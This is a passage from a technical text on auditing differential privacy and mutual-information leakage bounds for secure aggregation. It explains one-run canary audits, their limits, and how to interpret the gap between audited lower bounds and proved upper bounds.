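| 1,000 | 0.72 | 76.0% | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.072 | 58.8% | 0.023 |
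| 100,000 | 0.0072 | 52.8% | 0.0023 |

The test proves between an eighth and a third of the leakage, even though it is the best possible test and the leakage formula is exact. A choice between two candidates can prove at most 1 bit. Proving all 7.25 bits by identifying the right candidate from a list would require more than 150 candidates.

Reconstruction can give a tighter lower bound here. If each of an update's $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates has variance $v$ and an attacker's average squared error per coordinate is $e$, the leakage is at least $\frac d2\ln(v/e)$ nats. When the updates have mean zero, the best estimate of one update is the sum divided by the number of clients. With 100 clients, the squared error of this estimate is 99% of the variance, so the leakage is at least $500\ln(1/0.99)=5.03$ nats, or the full 7.25 bits. The error must be measured precisely, because measuring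 it as 99.5% would halve the result.

### Auditing differential privacy

A privacy audit uses attacks to find a lower bound on $\epsilon$. The traditional method trains repeatedly on two datasets that differ in one record and has an attacker guess which dataset was used. Ngo and colleagues used the resulting error rates to audit secure aggregation. To allow for chance, auditors replace each observed error rate with the upper end of its confidence interval (Xiang, Wang and Wang, *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, 2025).

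The number of runs limits the $\epsilon$ an audit can report. With 1,000 runs on each dataset and no wrong guesses, the 95% upper limit on each error rate is still about 0.3%. The audit can therefore report an $\epsilon$ of at most 5.8, even if the true value is infinite.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) replaces these repeated runs with a single one. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores how strongly the model seems to have learned each canary, then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. The auditor can abstain on the rest.

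If training satisfies $\epsilon$-DP with $\delta=0$, the probability of $k$ or more correct guesses, for any $k$, is no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$. If 75 of 100 guesses are right, the plain estimate of $\epsilon$ is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is 0.70.

A one-run audit can also test a leakage budget for a whole dataset. If an attacker guesses 55% of 1,000 independent canaries correctly on average, the release must reveal at least 7.2 bits about which ones were included. That would refute a budget of one nat (about 1.4 bits), even though each guess is only slightly better than chance. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor trains on one canary from each of several sets and guesses which one it was,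 so a single guess can prove more than 1 bit of leakage.

### What one-run audits miss

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify three reasons why a one-run audit can fall short of the true $\epsilon$, however good the attack. They illustrate each with a procedure that has no finite $\epsilon$:

- The release may expose only a few people. The name-and-shame mechanism reveals one record, so an auditor who has to guess about many canaries is right about half the time.
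- Harmful outputs may be rare. If a procedure publishes the whole dataset with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, the expected accuracy is only 50.5%.
- The canaries may hide one another. If the release states only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even, it reveals nothing about any one of them to someone who does not know the others.

An exact count combines the last two problems. The auditor's best guess is right 75% of the time with three canaries, as in the coin example, but only 51.3% of the time with 1,000, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the number of canaries grows. Yet the count has no finite $\epsilon$ for any number of canaries.

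Secure aggregation releases exact sums, so a reassuring one-run audit is weak evidence that it satisfies DP. The same audit is better suited to testing a mutual-information bound. Keinan and colleagues say it measures protection for the average record, under typical outputs, against an attacker with partial knowledge, and a leakage bound under a fixed prior has the same limits. For the count of 1,000 canaries, the attack's 51.3% accuracy gives a lower bound of about 64% of the true leakage about each canary.

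Xiang and colleagues state the effect of interference between canaries in bits. If $B_i$ records whether canary $i$ was included, $\hat B_i$ is the guess, $p_i$ is its error rate and $B_{-i}$ stands for all the other canaries, then

$$1-h(p_i)\le I(B_i;\hat B_i)\le I(B_i;\hat B_i\mid B_{-i})\le u,$$

where $u$ is the most that the DP guarantee allows. For $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, $u$ is 0.160 bits, so an error rate below 26.9% would refute the guarantee. If the other canaries influence the guess, the second inequality is strict, and the audit cannot reach $u$.

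Canaries don't interfere with each other if each one changes a different coordinate of the sum. Xiang and colleagues obtained nearly exact results this way for sums with added Gaussian noise. They conclude that a single run is not enough when there are many more canaries than coordinates. They also used their method to find a mistake in a published training algorithm, which divided gradients by the batch size before clipping them and so added far too little noise.

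Canaries with their own coordinates are unsuitable for testing masking. If no other client's update varies in that coordinate, the exact sum exposes the canary completely, but a masking bound doesn't cover such an update. The canaries should come from the distribution that the bound assumes, though they can still be chosen to interfere less with each other. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) select and adjust canaries so that each strongly affects its own score but hardly affects the others. On three image datasets, this revealed more leakage than earlier one-run designs and used up to a hundred times less computation.

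An audit's result also depends on what the auditor can see. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits based only on the finished model's outputs are much looser than audits with access to the training process, and may understate the risk. In federated learning, an audit of what the server can learn should use the sums from every round.

### Reading the gap

If the lower bound from an audit exceeds the proved upper bound by more than chance can explain, then the proof, an assumption or the software is wrong. If the two bounds are close, the upper bound is tight. If the lower bound is far below the upper bound, the upper bound may be loose or the attack may be weak.

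Keinan and colleagues audited DP-SGD with a proved $\epsilon$ of 2. The auditor could insert any gradients and see every intermediate model. With 100 guesses, the average lower bound on $\epsilon$ was 0.49 when each canary had its own coordinate and 0.62 when eight shared one, because more canaries gave the auditor more confident guesses to choose from. Some of the gap between these bounds and 2 is statistical, since even an auditor who reached the 88% accuracy that $\epsilon=2$ permits would typically report only about 1.5 after 100 guesses. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger audits found the standard analysis of DP-SGD to be tight, so the rest of the gap does not show that the proof is loose.

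The choice of attack can change which training method looks more private. Ji and colleagues ran two membership attacks on centralised and decentralised training without secure aggregation. They scored each attack by how often it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. The attack based on gradients scored 0.74 on centralised training and 0.54 on decentralised training. The attack based on the model's error scored 0.52 and 0.57 respectively, which makes decentralised training look less private.

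To test a masking bound, it helps to run the same attack on real updates and on simulated Gaussian updates with the same covariance and number of clients. The leakage in the simulation is known, so if the attack recovers less than that, the shortfall comes from the attack. If the attack succeeds clearly more often on real updates, the Gaussian formula probably understates their leakage. If it does equally well on both, the formula has passed this test, though a different attack might still exploit a pattern that the simulation lacks.

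The attack must also use the full release. For FedAttr, that means the separate subset sums as well as the averaged estimates.
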